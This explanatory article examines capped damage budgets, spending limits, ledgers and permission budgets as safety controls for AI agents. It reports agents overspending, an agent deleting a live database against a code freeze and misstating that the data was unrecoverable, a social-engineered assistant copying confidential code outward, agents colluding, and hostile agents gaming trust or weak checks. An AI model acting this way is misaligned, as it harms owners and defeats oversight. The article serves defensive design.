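# Capping total damage as a design principle in AI safety

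## What it means to cap total damage

A cap on total damage is a limit on all the harm an AI system can do for as long as it runs. The system's designers or owners set the cap before the system starts work. The idea attracts AI safety researchers because it requires little knowledge of the system itself. The cap is imposed from outside, by limiting the money, access or influence the system has to work with, and it is meant to hold even if the system turns out to be careless or hostile.

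An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks on its own by placing orders, sending messages or running code. For example, one owner might give an agent a prepaid card holding $100 and no other means of payment. Another might link an agent to the company's bank account after a trial in which it lost an average of $1 a day through mistaken purchases. The prepaid card limits the first owner's loss from purchases to $100, even on the worst possible day. The second owner doesn't know how much the agent could lose on its worst day, because the trial measured only an average.

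Suppose the $1 average is exactly right. The agent might lose $1 every day, or it might lose nothing on almost every day and have a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of losing $100,000. Both average $1 a day, but a small firm would not survive the $100,000 loss. A trial of 1,000 days would miss the large loss about 99 times out of 100, while a company running 10,000 copies of the agent would have one about every ten days. More generally, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that developers may test a system on thousands or even millions of inputs, and the system may then receive billions in use.

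### Three kinds of bound

In the literature, "bounded" refers to several different guarantees. Here, *L* is the total loss in one run of a system, from start to stop, and *B* is the limit. A *hard cap* means *L* ≤ *B* in every run, whatever the system does. An *expected bound* means the average of *L* over many runs is at most *B*, though *L* can exceed *B* in a single run. A *conditional bound* means the limit is guaranteed only if a stated assumption is true, for example that estimates of harm are never too low.

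A bound on expected loss also limits how often large losses occur. By Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, if the average loss is at most $1, the chance of losing *x* dollars or more is at most 1/*x*. The agent with the ruinous day reaches this limit exactly. But the inequality doesn't cap the size of a loss, and a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a billion dollars also averages $1. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers must hold much larger reserves when losses are more variable, even if the expected loss is the same, and once a single loss can dwarf the rest of the portfolio, selling more policies no longer spreads the risk.

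*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares a hard cap on total damage with a limit on average damage in a very small example. (Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward.) At each step the program can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. With a "total damage budget" of five that must hold in every run, the best policy goes left five times and then right. With a limit of *c* on average damage, the best policy the paper gives goes left with probability *c*/(1 + *c*) at every step, however much damage it has already done. When *c* is five, the two policies have the same average damage and the same average reward. But under the limit on average damage, one episode in six does no damage, about one in three does more than five units, and about one in 38 does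 twenty or more. At least in this toy case, the hard cap does not reduce average reward. It does require the program to keep track of the damage done so far, and the paper proves that policies that look only at the current situation are not good enough.

A bound that depends on assumptions can limit total damage in every run or only on average. *CASEL* (2026) presents a method for deciding which of an agent's actions may run directly. It proves that expected total harm stays within a budget if the harm estimate for each step is at least the true expected harm. The paper calls this "conditional accounting, not a reliability guarantee", which seems accurate.

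### Charge, ledger and gate

A budget enforces a cap through three things outside the AI system. A *charge* is the amount an action takes from the budget before it may run. A *ledger* records the charges already made. A *gate* blocks any action whose charge exceeds the remaining budget.

1. The owner fixes a budget *B*, and the ledger starts empty.
2. The system proposes an action, and the gate obtains its charge, which is zero or more.
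3. If the charge is larger than what remains of *B*, the gate refuses the action.
4. Otherwise the gate enters the charge in the ledger, and only then does the action run.

With a budget of 100, for instance, the gate allows actions with charges of 40 and 35, which leaves 25. It then blocks an action with a charge of 30 but still allows a later one with a charge of 20.

Total charges can never exceed *B*. Let *r* be the amount that remains, starting at *B*. The gate accepts a charge *c* only if *c* ≤ *r*, so the new remainder *r* − *c* is never negative. Since the charges made so far always add up to *B* − *r*, their total is at most *B*.

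The proof does not depend on the system's intelligence, training or motives. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses the same argument for a gate that can do more than refuse an action that would exceed the cap. It can also pass the action to a human or replace it with a safer default, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it.

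The order of the steps matters, though, because two actions that check the balance at the same moment may both pass when the budget covers only one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore has the system update the budget record in one indivisible step before each action executes. An agent with $10 left may also take an action that usually costs $2 but occasionally costs $500, and deducting the actual cost afterwards would record the overspending without preventing it. According to *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), subtracting costs as they occur in reinforcement learning enforces the limit when outcomes are certain but fails when they are random.

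### When a cap on charges is a cap on damage

So far the proof limits only the charges recorded in a ledger. It also limits damage if three conditions hold: each charge is at least as large as the harm the action does, every harmful action goes through the gate, and nobody can refill the budget or start a second one. Total harm is then at most the total charges, which are at most *B*. If a designer has to assume one of these conditions instead of enforcing it, the limit on damage depends on that assumption being true.

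The condition on charges is easy to meet when the harm is wasted money, because a shop states the price before the sale. Most other harms must be estimated, and an estimate that is right on average is not enough, because the charge must cover the worst outcome. For example, to calculate how much budget a situation requires, Castellano and colleagues take the worst outcome that could follow an action and count a full unit of damage wherever damage has any chance of occurring.

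Charges can also fall short because harm accumulates. Suppose the harm from leaked customer records grows with the square of their number, so five records do 25 units of harm. A flat charge of one unit per record totals only five. Chen avoids this by charging for the change in cumulative exposure. Copying the records one at a time then incurs charges of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which total 25, so the agent gains nothing by splitting the job. This works only within a single account that tracks everything relevant to the harm. An agent can escape the rising charge by opening new sessions, relabeling its actions or working through a proxy, unless the account's rules add all of that activity together.

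The gate must also be enforced. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) build agent software around a gate that the working agent cannot write to. When they applied their own measurements to the paper, they found six cases of a declared bound that nothing enforced, including one among the premises of their own proposition. A cap can also fail if some actions use none of the budget. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that a run with budget *R* lasts at most *R*/*c* steps if each step uses at least *c*. If an action that uses no budget is available, the run can continue indefinitely, and so can any harm that action does.

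Refusing an action can also do damage. A gate that halts a half-finished database migration, or cuts off the program that holds a safety valve open, causes harm that is not counted against the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar describe "unrecoverable" states, from which no sequence of later actions can prevent a violation. A gate that first intervenes in such a state is too late. One remedy is to keep part of the budget for stopping. Bhardwaj and colleagues set aside a reserve so that an agent that hits its limit still leaves a written handover.

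Refills are sometimes hard to recognise. In the same authors' software, a step that fails late in a job can send work back to an earlier step and restore that step's allowance of attempts. If each step has its own repair allowance, two steps can keep repairing each other for ever without either allowance running out. The software therefore has one repair allowance, *R*, for the whole job, which limits total attempts to (*R* + 1) times what they would be without repairs.

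If sub-agents get budgets of their own, total spending can exceed the original cap. *Bounded Agents* makes each sub-agent inherit the amount its parent has already used. This works along a single chain, but on its own it does not cover sub-agents running in parallel. If a parent has spent $40 of a $100 budget and starts two sub-agents, each can spend another $60, bringing the total to $160. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) closes this gap by requiring a parent's own costs and the budgets it hands out to fit together within the parent's budget. Retries count against the same budget.

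People refill budgets too, often for good reasons. Some designs let an agent earn more authority through good behaviour, up to a fixed ceiling. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) shows that the ceiling is generally the only limit such a design guarantees against an adversary, because a hostile agent can behave well until it gets there. The lower limits along the way still reduce expected exposure, but guaranteeing a tighter limit requires tests that the agent cannot satisfy by its own efforts.

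### Totals, rates and inputs

Unlike a total limit of $100, a limit of $100 a day permits a loss of $36,500 in a year, and the total has no bound if the agent runs indefinitely. This is a *rate limit*. It is useful because it gives people time to intervene. If a reviewer reliably notices trouble and stops the agent within three days, the loss stays within $300, but that bound depends on the reviewer. A formula that appears to cap total harm may also limit only its rate. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a cumulative limit that must hold with probability one, but the formula discounts later harm, as is common in reinforcement learning. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a system that does one unit of harm at every step never has a discounted total above ten, however long it continues.

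The prepaid card caps the owner's loss at $100, but it does not cap what $100 can buy, which might be a hundred thousand fraudulent emails. For the people who receive them, the card caps only an input. Caps on inputs are attractive because inputs are easier to count than harm. The best-known input in AI policy is computing power. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes starting with a hard limit of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations on everything that goes into a model's output, including training, and a second limit of 10²⁰ operations per second. A system running at the maximum permitted speed would reach 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days, and the speed limit alone would let it continue.

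Aguirre proposes counting operations because advanced chips are scarce and inspectors can account for them. But computing power is a proxy for capability, and capability for risk, as Aguirre acknowledges, so nobody can tell from a count of 10²⁷ operations how much damage the resulting system could do. The relation also changes over time because algorithms keep getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate of improvement somewhat higher than earlier estimates did. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, after two years a fixed limit would allow systems that once needed four times as much computing. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms may eventually require a lower limit or make the amount of computing largely irrelevant.

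The limit may already need lowering. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December 2026 article by the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a tenth of Aguirre's starting limit. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous commenter called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power, though someone replied that the strongest models may well have used more. Kaplan discusses a different yardstick, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. This measure doesn't reflect the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same score could differ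 widely in how much harm they can do.

### Why accept a limit, and how much work it leaves

The case for capping total damage is that nobody can yet verify what a highly capable system will try to do in every situation. Designers can still restrict what it is able to do by making it strong in one well-understood domain, leaving it weak or without access elsewhere, and ensuring that people can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists but can do little else. The approach helps least where the useful ability is hard to separate from the dangerous one, as in some medical research, or where people understand the domain too poorly to know what limit would be safe.

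A high average success rate does not cap total damage. Navaie (2026) observes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI research would count a 99.9% success rate as excellent, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe.

One objection to capping damage is that a budget of zero satisfies every condition but is useless. If every useful action uses some of the budget, the gate refuses them all. Budgets slightly above zero may do little better. Chen notes that penalizing risk can push a system into refusing altogether when an action has no safer substitute, and *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) adds that an agent can stay within its budget, use all of it and still accomplish nothing. A limit can also restore some usefulness. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's coding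 agent, Codex CLI, which has a "full-auto" mode because a sandbox, a sealed-off working area on the computer, limits what it can break.

How much work a damage budget allows depends heavily on how much the gate charges for each action. Suppose there are a thousand useful actions, each of which normally does one cent of harm but could do as much as $50. If the budget is $100 and the gate charges for the worst case, it allows two actions and blocks the other 998, which together would probably have done less than $10 of harm. If the gate charges one cent per action, it allows all thousand and the ledger shows $10, but the actual harm could be as high as $50,000.

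## Spending limits on AI agents

Money is one of the easier losses to budget for, because sellers publish prices and every payment leaves a record. Agents already cause such losses. In one case that involved no attack, a global financial-services company assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value in one record, the tool it used to format records failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping, and each attempt set off more paid calls to other software. In under an hour it made over 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

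The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) set out the sequence of events in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. At $50,000 for 15,000 calls, the agent spent roughly $3.30 a call and more than $800 a minute. A $500 limit that blocked further calls would have stopped it after about 150 calls, in well under a minute. Churchill argues that the company needed a spending limit that software checks before each paid call, since a dashboard or a weekly report shows only money already spent.

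### Where a limit can sit

An owner can set a spending limit in the program that runs the agent, in the account with the model provider, or on the payment card.

The program that runs an agent sends requests to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and repeats. A spending limit in this program can count model calls and other purchases together, and it can stop one task without affecting the rest of the company. But it can't stop spending that bypasses the program. In a practice known as LLMjacking, criminals steal the keys that give software access to paid AI models and use or resell that access. The thief runs different software, so a limit in the owner's agent doesn't apply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks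 Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) cites charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

A spending limit on an account with a model supplier covers every request billed to that account, including a thief's, but it does not cover purchases from other companies. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, describes an agent whose owner asked it to scan a hobbyist network. The agent rented five large machines from Amazon's cloud service and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. A cap on the owner's account with a separate model supplier would not have limited any of this spending.

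A prepaid card limits an agent's spending with any seller that charges before delivering. Cloud companies often bill after delivering, and if the card declines the payment, the owner still owes the money. A card holding $100 would therefore have helped the owner of the network-scanning agent only if Amazon had refused to start the machines without payment.

### Alerts and hard limits

Model suppliers offer spend alerts and hard spend limits, which look similar on a settings page. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that an alert sends a notification and lets requests continue, while a hard limit makes further requests fail with an error. A monthly limit blocks requests only if the owner also turns on a separate setting, "Enforce a hard limit".

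In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported that limits on individual projects had stopped blocking requests and now only sent notifications. According to the customer, OpenAI's support staff confirmed this and said the documentation was wrong. OpenAI now documents hard limits again, but a project owner can test one by setting it to about a dollar and seeing whether requests fail once spending reaches it.

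OpenAI's hard limits can apply to a whole organisation or one project, and its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists a limit for a single access key. The narrower limits protect other users' access as well as the budget. If a company has only an organisation-wide limit, one runaway agent can exhaust it early in the month and block everyone else's work. Somebody will then want to raise the limit, but if the agent is still running, it can spend the extra money too.

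Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives monthly spending ceilings of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard customer tiers and none for customers with custom arrangements. Customers can set lower limits for the organisation or for a workspace, a subdivision of the account. A limit on the default workspace may not count some usage, including sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts, but the organisation's limit counts all usage.

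The same document lists separate limits on requests per minute. The lowest standard limit is 1,000, so an agent making 250 calls a minute, about the accounting agent's average, would stay well below it. Limits on the amount of text processed per minute might stop such an agent sooner, but they reset continuously and do not cap the total.

A supplier's spending limit can also rise without the customer asking. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that the company automatically moves customers to higher usage tiers as they spend more, and that the tier determines the monthly limit OpenAI assigns. An agent that overspends moderately for long enough could therefore help raise its own limit, so an owner who wants a fixed limit has to set one.

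Even then, the limit is not quite a hard cap. OpenAI warns that enforcement takes time and that recorded spending can "slightly exceed" the configured amount. It doesn't give a maximum for the excess, which depends on how fast the agent spends and how long enforcement takes. For the accounting agent, every minute of delay would have cost more than $800.

### How parallel calls overshoot, and how to stop them

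An agent can also exceed its spending limit when several calls start at once, even if the ledger updates without delay.

Suppose ten copies of an agent share a budget with $5 left, and each is about to make a call that costs $5. If all ten check the balance before any of them has paid, each sees enough money and goes ahead, and together they spend $50. In general, *n* copies making calls at price *p* can spend *np* when only *r* remains, an overshoot of *np* − *r*. The overshoot grows without limit as copies are added.

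Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a program that a company places between its developers and the model. The gateway compares a developer's recorded spending with the cap before each request but adds the request's cost only after the response, so requests that start together can all pass the check and push spending over the cap. OpenAI warns of a similar problem in ChatGPT workspaces, where requests already in progress may be charged after the credits run out and leave a small negative balance.

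The remedy is for the gate to check the balance and reserve the call's maximum possible cost in one indivisible step before the call begins. The first worker in the example reserves $5, the balance falls to zero, and the gate refuses the other nine. When the call ends, the gate records the actual cost and returns the rest.

Let *S* be the money already spent and *H* the money on hold. The gate allows a call with maximum price *m* only if *S* + *H* + *m* ≤ *B*. When the call ends at an actual price *a*, *S* goes up by *a* and *H* goes down by *m*. Since *a* is at most *m*, *S* + *H* cannot rise. Spending therefore stays within *B* however many workers run at once.

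The gate needs a maximum price in advance, but for a model call it can usually calculate one. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, so the gate can count the tokens in the request and set a maximum for the reply. For models it doesn't recognise, Anthropic's gateway uses a price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 100,000 input tokens and at most 20,000 output tokens can cost no more than $1. If the reply is only 4,000 tokens, the call costs 60 cents and the gate returns the other 40 cents.

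Reserving the maximum cost of each call slows work down. If twenty workers share $10 and each must reserve $1, only ten can start together. But if every call turns out to cost 60 cents, the gate can admit more workers as the refunds come back, and it eventually allows sixteen calls, the most that $10 can buy at that price. The refunds are possible because the bill shows what each call cost, which is a large advantage of money over most other harms. A gate that counts the worst possible data leak against its cap cannot safely restore that amount afterwards, because nobody may know whether the data leaked.

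Reservations are awkward to handle when a worker crashes halfway through a call, because the gate may not know whether the supplier will charge for it. Releasing the reservation risks overspending, and keeping it leaves money idle. Anthropic's gateway doesn't use reservations. When a call is interrupted, it charges for the text already sent, at an estimated four characters per token, so that a developer can't escape the cap by breaking off each reply early.

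The ledger may also be unavailable. If Anthropic's gateway can't read its database within two seconds, by default it lets the request through without enforcing the cap, so that a database failure doesn't stop everyone's work. A company can set it to refuse requests instead.

A company can also misread what a cap covers. In the same gateway, a cap of $100 a day on a group of contractors applies to each contractor separately, so thirty contractors can spend a total of $3,000 a day without anyone exceeding the limit.

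### Automatic refills

Prepayment may be the simplest hard cap on an agent's spending, but it works only if the account doesn't reload automatically. Sellers of AI services would rather not cut off a paying customer. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, automatic reloading is on by default for new customers. When the balance falls below a chosen threshold, OpenAI charges the customer's card to top up the account. Anthropic also offers automatic reloading.

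If each automatic reload adds $50, an agent can spend the starting balance plus $50 for every reload it triggers. Nothing in this arrangement limits the number of reloads, so total spending has no cap. OpenAI lets customers set a monthly maximum for automatic reloads. A $200 maximum would allow $2,400 of automatic reloads in a year, on top of the starting balance and any manual purchases, which don't count towards the maximum.

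Monthly spending limits also renew. Anthropic's monthly limit resets at midnight UTC on the first of the month, so an agent that goes wrong shortly before then can use up one month's limit and start on the next. With a $1,000 limit, the owner could lose $2,000 overnight.

Switching off automatic reloads restores a cap, but customers can still slightly exceed it. OpenAI allows for a delay between credits running out and access stopping, and it deducts any negative balance from the customer's next purchase. It advises customers, "Do not rely on the prepaid balance as an instantaneous spending cutoff." Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, absorbs the excess itself. A post on its forum, *API Billing behaviour*, explains that an account may show a negative balance after suspension, but that the company won't try to collect it. A prepaid account on those terms comes close to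 a hard cap on what the customer can spend with that supplier.

### Knowing the largest bill before the job starts

An account limit stops a job that has already gone wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues designed *Bounded Loops* so that an owner can calculate the worst case before letting the job start. Each step has a maximum number of attempts, and the whole job shares one repair allowance, *R*. If the steps allow *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on up to *m*ₖ attempts, the job can make at most (*R* + 1)(*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₖ) attempts in total.

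For example, a job with four steps, three attempts per step and two repairs can make at most 4 × 3 × (1 + 2) = 36 attempts. If the software stops every attempt at $2, the job cannot cost more than $72. The cutoff has to work during an attempt, because one attempt can contain thousands of paid calls. Many systems check spending only between attempts, which would not have stopped the accounting agent if its whole hour had been a single attempt. The software in *Bounded Loops* also enforces its ceiling during an attempt.

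The paper proves that the job ends within the stated number of attempts and that the software never reports a job as done unless an independent check has given a verdict on every step. The authors tested the limit on spending within an attempt but did not prove that it holds. In the example, the limit of 36 attempts is therefore proved, but the $2 limit on each attempt depends on the code working as intended.

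The authors found six unenforced bounds in their own work, and a later audit found three checks that relied on information from the thing they were supposed to check. A spending limit would have the same fault as those checks if its ledger recorded whatever cost the agent reported.

A worker can also stay within the budget without doing the job. In a catalogue of 69 jobs, the authors found 47 checks that could pass even when the thing they were meant to check was missing, so a worker could delete a file and finish cheaply on the first attempt. After the authors repaired the checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged results passed. When they introduced new kinds of damage, 23.3% got through.

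### Sharing a budget with sub-agents

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* proves that an agent and all the agents below it stay within the first agent's budget if every parent agent follows one rule: its own use plus the budgets it gives its sub-agents must fit within its budget. A sub-agent with no sub-agents of its own can't exceed its budget, because the software tracks its use and stops it. Its parent's branch uses at most the parent's own use plus the sub-agents' budgets, and the rule keeps that sum within the parent's budget. The same argument applies at each level up to the first agent. The software checks the planned budgets before it makes any model call, so a plan that doesn't fit never starts.

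The paper's budgets cover reasoning steps, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handovers between agents. In its worked example, the first agent has a budget of 30 steps, 100 tool calls and 500,000 tokens. It gives three sub-agents a total of 30 steps, 100 tool calls and 160,000 tokens. This fits within the budget but leaves the first agent no steps or tool calls for itself, so if it uses even one, the total exceeds its budget.

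An owner who wants a limit in dollars has to multiply these quantities by their prices. At the rates Anthropic's gateway assumes for an unknown model, 500,000 tokens cost $2.50 if they are all input and $12.50 if they are all output. A safe estimate prices every token as output and adds the cost of any paid tools.

The proof assumes that each use of a tool has a fixed, known cost. If costs are random and the budget covers only their average, the guarantee limits only expected spending. Suppose ten sub-agents share $100, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of costing $100 and otherwise costs nothing. The average total is $100, which is within budget, but there is about a 26% chance that two or more sub-agents incur the large cost and the total is at least $200.

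The paper sketches a better guarantee for cases where the cost of each step stays close to its average. It relies on the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits the probability that many small variations add up to a large one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, each costing 10 cents on average and never more than 20. The average bill is $100, and by the inequality, the chance of a bill of $110 or more is below 0.7%. The bill could still reach $200 in principle. Reserving 20 cents before every call would rule out overspending, though the agent might have to stop before it finished all 1,000 calls.

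### Letting an agent pay shops

An agent that shops for its owner deals with many sellers, so a limit in one supplier's account is not enough. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025 with partners including Mastercard and American Express, attaches the limit to the purchase. The buyer signs a *mandate*, a digital statement of what the agent may buy, and the signature makes any later change detectable. Buyers who are present sign for the exact basket and price, while those who want the agent to act later, for instance when concert tickets go on sale, sign the conditions in advance.

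In the first version, the data format for those conditions had a required expiry date, an optional list of merchants and an optional list of products. If the buyer left out the list of merchants, the agent could use any suitable merchant. The format had no separate field for an amount, so a condition such as "under $200" had to go into a description in ordinary language. A payment company can enforce a number automatically, but it has to interpret a description and may misread it.

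A precise price limit may cap the price of each purchase but not total spending. If a mandate lets an agent buy a ticket for up to $200 until Friday, the agent could buy one every hour unless somebody records that it has already used the mandate. The buyer's signature on the mandate proves what they agreed to, but capping the total also requires a running record of the agent's purchases.

The payment network's rules and the law, not AP2, determine who pays when something goes wrong. The signed mandate serves as evidence. In the United States, a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card is at most $50, but it would be hard to call a purchase unauthorised when the buyer signed a mandate that allows it. So if the agent buys something useless within the mandate's terms, the buyer will probably bear the loss unless the shop accepts a return. The buyer has a much better case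 if the agent goes outside those terms.

### What money doesn't measure

These limits all cap someone's bill, which may be the smallest part of the harm. At $3.30 a call, a $100 limit would still have allowed the accounting agent about thirty calls. The company had given the agent direct access to change its billing databases, and one bad change could cost more than all the calls together. Churchill recommends letting such an agent only propose corrections, which limits its permissions rather than its spending.

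Some harmful actions cost almost nothing. In a test that Pogorelec describes, Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then copied confidential code to an outside account that the testers controlled. No plausible spending limit would have prevented this, because copying files is among the cheapest things an agent does.

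More elaborate attacks could be cheap too. If a model could break into a company's network for $150 in usage charges, a customer on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, which has a limit of $500 a month, could pay for three break-ins a month. If a newer model could do it for $50, the same limit would allow ten.

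## Permission budgets for AI agents

Most software permissions are yes-or-no, so an agent with permission to delete one record can usually delete a million. A permission budget sets a limit that shrinks with each use, such as 20 deletions, 500 reads or ten emails. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of an agent that responds to computer failures and may make at most 20 changes to live systems. They keep a separate budget for each kind of harm and don't allow transfers between budgets, so an agent can't exchange unspent dollars for extra deletions.

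A permission budget needs something outside the model to enforce it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. According to SaaStr, Lemkin repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, and the agent still deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the rule against unapproved changes was in a text file that the model read. The agent had direct access to the live database throughout, so the freeze depended entirely on the model following the text. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's conclusion that there was "no way to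 enforce a code freeze" in such products.

The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones. An agent confined to the development database has, in effect, a budget of zero deletions on the live one, however it interprets its instructions.

The unit of the budget matters too. By the agent's account, a single command wiped the database. A budget of 20 commands would have allowed it, while a budget of 20 deleted records would have blocked it, provided the gate could count the records to be deleted before the command ran.

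### Weighting resources by blast radius

Counting records treats a calendar entry and a customer's personal file as equally harmful to lose. *Bounded Agents* gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 for its "blast radius", the damage that could follow if an agent misused it. The default formula is:

weight = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope measures how many people or systems the damage would reach. Sending an email outside the company, for example, scores 0.7 for scope, 1.0 for irreversibility because nobody can recall it, and 0.5 for sensitivity. Its weight is 0.28 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.78. The paper's other sample weights are 0.14 for a user's calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.88 for a production database.

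For each action, the gate adds the weight of the resource used to a running total, and each session has a ceiling on that total. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's total starts at its parent's current total. The sub-agent can use only resources that its parent could use. Its ceiling is 70% of its parent's by default and can't be higher than its parent's.

Suppose a person starts agent A with a ceiling of 2.00. A edits a shared document and then delegates to B, which changes a calendar entry and delegates to C.

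| Agent | Ceiling | Count at start | Left at start | Action before delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | Edits a document (0.40) |
| B | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Changes a calendar entry (0.14) |
| C | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.44 | None |

If an attacker takes over C, the remaining 0.44 is enough to change one document or three calendar entries. It is not enough to open a customer's record, send an outside email or access the production database, even if C has permission to do all three. B's starting budget was large enough for any one of them.

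Let *M* be the parent's ceiling and *U* the amount it has used. The child's ceiling *M*′ is at most *M*, and its starting count *U*′ is at least *U*, so *M*′ − *U*′ is at most *M* − *U*. Any resource that fits within the child's remaining budget would therefore have fit within the parent's. Since the child's list of permitted resources contains only resources on the parent's list, the child cannot access anything the parent could not. The same reasoning applies each time an agent delegates. *Bounded Agents* also reports that the software made the expected decision in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps.

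### Sub-agents working in parallel

The containment argument doesn't cover what several sub-agents do together, as in the earlier case where a $100 budget allowed $160 of spending. If A has used 0.40 and starts three copies of B at once, each copy can send one outside email and reach a count of 1.18, which is under its ceiling of 1.40. But the total is 0.40 + 3 × 0.78 = 2.74, which exceeds A's ceiling of 2.00.

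The theorem is still true in this example, because no copy of B can reach anything that A couldn't. But the cap on total damage fails, because the possible total grows with every copy A starts. The cap can fail even with one sub-agent. If B uses its full 1.00 and A then resumes with its old count of 0.40, A can use another 1.60, for a total of 3.00. The proof doesn't require anyone to add B's use back to A's count, so an owner who wants a cap on the whole session has to add that rule.

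One remedy is for every agent in the session to draw on a single ledger. Another is for the parent agent to divide its remaining budget among its sub-agents, as in the token budgets of the previous section. Zhu and Wang examine what happens to both approaches when computers crash or lose contact with each other.

If the network splits and each side keeps a copy of the ledger showing one deletion left, both sides can use it. Waiting for the connection to return avoids this but stops the work. Zhu and Wang prove that if a unit of the budget hasn't been assigned in advance, keeping it usable on both sides risks double use. Assigning every unit in advance is safe but wasteful. If ten sub-agents split 20 deletions evenly, one with three records to delete has to stop after two, even if the other nine delete nothing.

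Returning unused units safely is difficult. In one example, a coordinator may authorise two payments and gives one unit to each of two workers. The second worker makes its payment. The first sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes the payment failed and gives the unit to the second worker, which pays again. The first worker's payment then goes through late, making three payments on a budget of two. A longer wait wouldn't fix this, because at any deadline the coordinator can't tell a failed payment from a delayed reply.

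Zhu and Wang's system therefore keeps the unit charged until the payment service proves either that the payment happened or that it never can. If neither proof arrives, the unit is permanently lost. The resulting bound assumes, among other things, that agents cannot bypass the gate and that the gate can enforce a maximum charge for each action. The bound held in simulations of crashes, repeated messages and late completions, but Zhu and Wang haven't tested it in a deployed product. The system wastes some budget, and a sub-agent that is cut off with no budget left may have to refuse work indefinitely.

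Agents that nobody meant to connect can also pool their budgets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents acted together. Unless the agents in such a group share a ledger, their individual limits add up. If 300 agents may each send ten emails, the group can send 3,000, just as fake identities multiply a limit on each account. Putting all 300 on one ledger with a budget of ten would limit the group to ten emails, but the first agent to go wrong could use up everyone's. A workable compromise is probably to give each agent a small limit and the group a larger one, and to have the gate check both.

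### Who sets the weights

In *Bounded Agents*, the organisation that deploys the agents sets the weights, and the agents can't change them. The paper suggests starting from documents many companies already have, such as data classifications and analyses of what an outage would cost. If one resource is worse than another on all three factors, its weight must be at least as high. Apart from this rule, the scores are a matter of judgment.

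According to the paper, the proof works for any consistent weights, and their values affect "only the tightness of the bound". This is true of the theorem, which compares what a sub-agent can reach with what its parent can. A weight that is too low is a more serious problem for a cap on damage. Suppose someone mistakenly gives customers' personal records the weight of a calendar entry, 0.14. A ceiling of 2.00 that should allow an agent to open two records would then allow fourteen, and the ledger would show a total of 1.96 with no sign of an error.

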